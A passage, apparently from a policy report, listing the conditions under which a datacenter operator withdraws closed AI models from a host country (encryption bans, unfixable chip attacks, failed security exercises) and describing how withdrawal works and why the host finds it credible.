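| The host bans foreign custodians, strong encryption or sending camera footage abroad | All closed models, before the ban takes effect | The host lifts the ban |
| Researchers publish an attack on the site's chips that the operator can neither fix nor detect | The newest model | The operator has installed a fix or different chips |
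| The site fails the same exercise twice | The newest model | The site passes a new exercise |

To remove a model, the operator stops renewing its leases, destroys the local copies of its keys and shreds the disks that held it. Customers can then use a copy of the model hosted in another country, though its answers arrive more slowly. The operator can keep using the building, because the same chips can run an open model the next day. Since the operator loses much less by withdrawing a model than by leaving the country, the host has more reason to believe that it would withdraw one.
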